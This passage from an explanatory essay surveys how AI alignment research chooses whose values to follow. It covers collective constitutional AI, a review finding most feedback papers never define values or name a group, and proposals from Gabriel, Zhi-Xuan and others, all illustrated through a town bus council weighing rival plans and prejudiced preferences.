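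Some developers have given the public a larger role. In constitutional AI, developers train a model to follow a written list of values, called a constitution. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* notes that researchers usually take this list as given, which in practice may mean that a company's board chooses it. It cites collective constitutional AI, a process by Huang and colleagues that draws the list from public input instead. This lets people propose what matters as well as rate answers, but it does not formally guarantee that a minority's concerns will make the final list.

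Voting rules for choosing several winners could decide which features count. Suppose the bus council has room for three features. Commuters, now 40% of the town, vote for frequency, punctuality and speed. Pensioners (30%) vote for coverage, and riverside residents (30%) vote for quiet. If the three features with the most votes win, the commuters' features fill the whole list. A more proportional rule halves the weight of people's votes once one of their features is on the list. Frequency still wins the first place, but the commuters' remaining votes then count for 20% instead of 40%, so coverage and quiet take the other two places with 30% each.

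This protects sizeable minorities, but not a lone wheelchair user who needs ramps. The council might have to include accessibility regardless of the vote. It would also have to decide whether punctuality and frequency are separate features, because a group that gets two versions of its concern onto the list gains influence under any method that treats features equally.

### What alignment research says about values

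*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers handle these choices. The reviewers started from four influential papers on training models with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 that dealt with value alignment in more than a cursory way. They then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

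Of the 94 papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. In 91%, the researchers didn't name a specific group whose values the system should follow. Only 29 papers gave the number of people who rated answers, and it was usually below 100. Some researchers used language models as raters, which can leave no human raters.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Smart and colleagues' annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and about 80% of the time on whether it stated whose values it used. The sample was also likely to consist mostly of papers that rely on preferences, because the search started from papers about human feedback. But even if the errors were large, most of the papers would still not name a group.

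One exception was a 2022 OpenAI paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which described the target as "the stated preferences of a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". That group is narrow, but readers at least know whose preferences were used. If a council published a similar sentence about its bus survey, the nurse from the next village could object much more easily.

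Some alignment researchers don't need a theory of values. Smart and colleagues quote a paper that aims to keep a superhuman AI researcher from causing a catastrophe, and assumes that this doesn't require solving hard questions about values first. That assumption is reasonable for preventing outcomes that nearly everyone opposes, but less reasonable for a paper that claims to align a chatbot with human values in general.

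Gabriel also doubts that researchers can solve the technical problem first and add any values they like later. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, so it fits moral theories that tell people to maximise something. It may be harder to make such a system respect rights, which forbid some actions even when they would increase the total benefit. If the town's residents think every neighbourhood has a right to a bus stop, a method that only adds up scores has already left out part of their values.

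### Alternatives to adding up preferences

Gabriel proposes aligning AI with principles that people with different values can all accept as fair. He objects to aggregating preferences because they are often inconsistent and an unreliable guide to what people really want, and because maximising their satisfaction ignores how benefits are distributed. He argues that even if we found the true moral theory, reasonable people would still disagree with it, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on them.

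One way to find fair principles is to look for ones that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights. This works best for ruling options out. Rights against violence are widely supported but don't determine which bus plan to run. Rights to particular services give more guidance, but fewer people support them.

Agreement on principles can also be shallow. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that converged on five principles, including transparency, privacy and fairness. The documents differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies wrote the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa and South America were among the underrepresented regions.

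A second way is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's thought experiment in which they don't know their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who might be either a pensioner or a commuter could reasonably want to protect whoever does worst. She would then reject A and B, each of which gives one group a score of 1, and choose the compromise plan M, whose lowest score is 1.9. But finding who does worst means comparing a commuter's frequency score with a pensioner's coverage score, which requires the same common scale that made adding up preferences controversial.

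Gabriel's third approach is democratic, in that people discuss principles and vote on them. A defender of aggregation can reply that the same problem recurs, since votes on principles can also produce cycles. Gabriel accepts that risk and hopes that public debate will at least build support for the better proposals.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with standards that stakeholders negotiate for its social role, so a chatbot and a self-driving car would follow different rules. They argue that the ratings developers collect are often judgments about whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not statements of what the raters want for themselves. Adding up the ratings may therefore not measure what developers need to know. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but adding up their enjoyment leaves out the copyright holders' claims. Zhi-Xuan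 and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto.

Stakeholders may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that designers can use standards people would agree to under suitable conditions, and that agreeing on standards is easier than agreeing on a scale for ranking every outcome. They add that people can run separate systems where each system hardly affects anyone else. That doesn't help the bus town, which has one network. Commuters and pensioners could probably agree that no bus should run past bedrooms at 3 a.m. and that every district needs some service. Those standards would improve the shortlist, but A and B might both meet them.

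*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* accepts aggregation but objects to how developers do it now: a few people make most of the decisions, and standard training methods treat disagreement among raters as noise. It proposes giving stakeholders a say at every stage, starting with whether to build the system at all. Residents could set conditions in advance, such as a maximum wait. Taking the median of their answers would limit the influence of anyone who exaggerates.

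Developers could also test whether taking part ever leaves a stakeholder worse off, by comparing the system's outputs with and without her stated preferences. This audit would be useful, but it would cover only people already included as stakeholders. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't specify who the stakeholders are or how to assess their relative importance.

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Gabriel and colleagues object that preferences don't include reasons. If someone puts her career before her relationships, a ranking can't show whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. When one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the rankings make a reasoned disagreement look like a difference in taste. They call for "thick" models of value, which would record how values support each other and distinguish values from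 passing fads or addictions.

They have a similar complaint about values written as plain text, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Text can include reasons, but it has no fixed structure that separates a value from a slogan.

Knowing residents' reasons would help the bus council. If riverside residents want quiet because they work night shifts, the council could run louder buses in the evening and quieter ones in the morning, a plan nobody would find by counting votes on A and B. A defender of partial preferences can accept this and attach a reason to each comparison. Thick models also require someone to decide what counts as a real value, and that person could dismiss a minority's concern as a fad. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

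### Describing values and endorsing them

Suppose plan N is plan A without the stop at a housing estate that the rest of the town looks down on. Some people elsewhere in town prefer N because it keeps the estate's residents out of the centre, and everyone else outside the estate is indifferent. If the council doesn't survey the estate, the unanimity rule ranks N above A. A preorder can record this preference as accurately as a preference for quieter engines, and nothing in it marks either one as worse.

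Surveying the estate only partly solves the problem. Its residents prefer A, so N no longer ranks above A. But A doesn't rank above N either, because the unanimity rule also gives prejudiced residents a veto. A majority vote could be worse, since the estate may be a small part of the town.

The same thing can happen with training data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice certain forms of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their ratings will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the raters the harm would affect most. Deciding whose ratings to trust more is a moral judgment that can't be derived from the ratings.

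Gabriel argues that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. Past societies accepted serious injustices, and ours may too. An AI system that follows present opinion too closely could make those mistakes harder to correct.

One response is to exclude people with dangerous values. Baum considers leaving out violent psychopaths, who might teach self-driving cars to drive dangerously, but notes that ideas about who counts as mad have changed greatly over time. Excluding people also removes their harmless preferences. For example, excluding a resident because she dislikes the estate would also ignore her legitimate interest in how long she waits for a bus.

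Another option is to use the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought more carefully. Baum doubts that this reliably gives better results, and cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that people should stop having children. A person may not even have a single set of preferences to start from. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her views on how people should drive will save energy, and either could be said to follow her values.

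The council could also refuse to count "keeps people from the estate out" as a feature. But if it asks people to rank whole plans, their prejudice will still affect the rankings, and some may hide it by saying they prefer N because it is quieter. Asking for reasons would expose prejudice only in people who answer honestly. A firmer safeguard is a rule, adopted before the survey, that no plan may remove a stop because of who lives nearby. The council would have to defend that rule on moral or legal grounds, and should keep it even if the survey shows that most residents oppose it.

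The council should still record what residents said about N, along with its decision not to act on those answers. If it deleted them, the estate's residents couldn't find out how much hostility they face, and nobody could check whether the council had also dismissed a reasonable complaint about noise.
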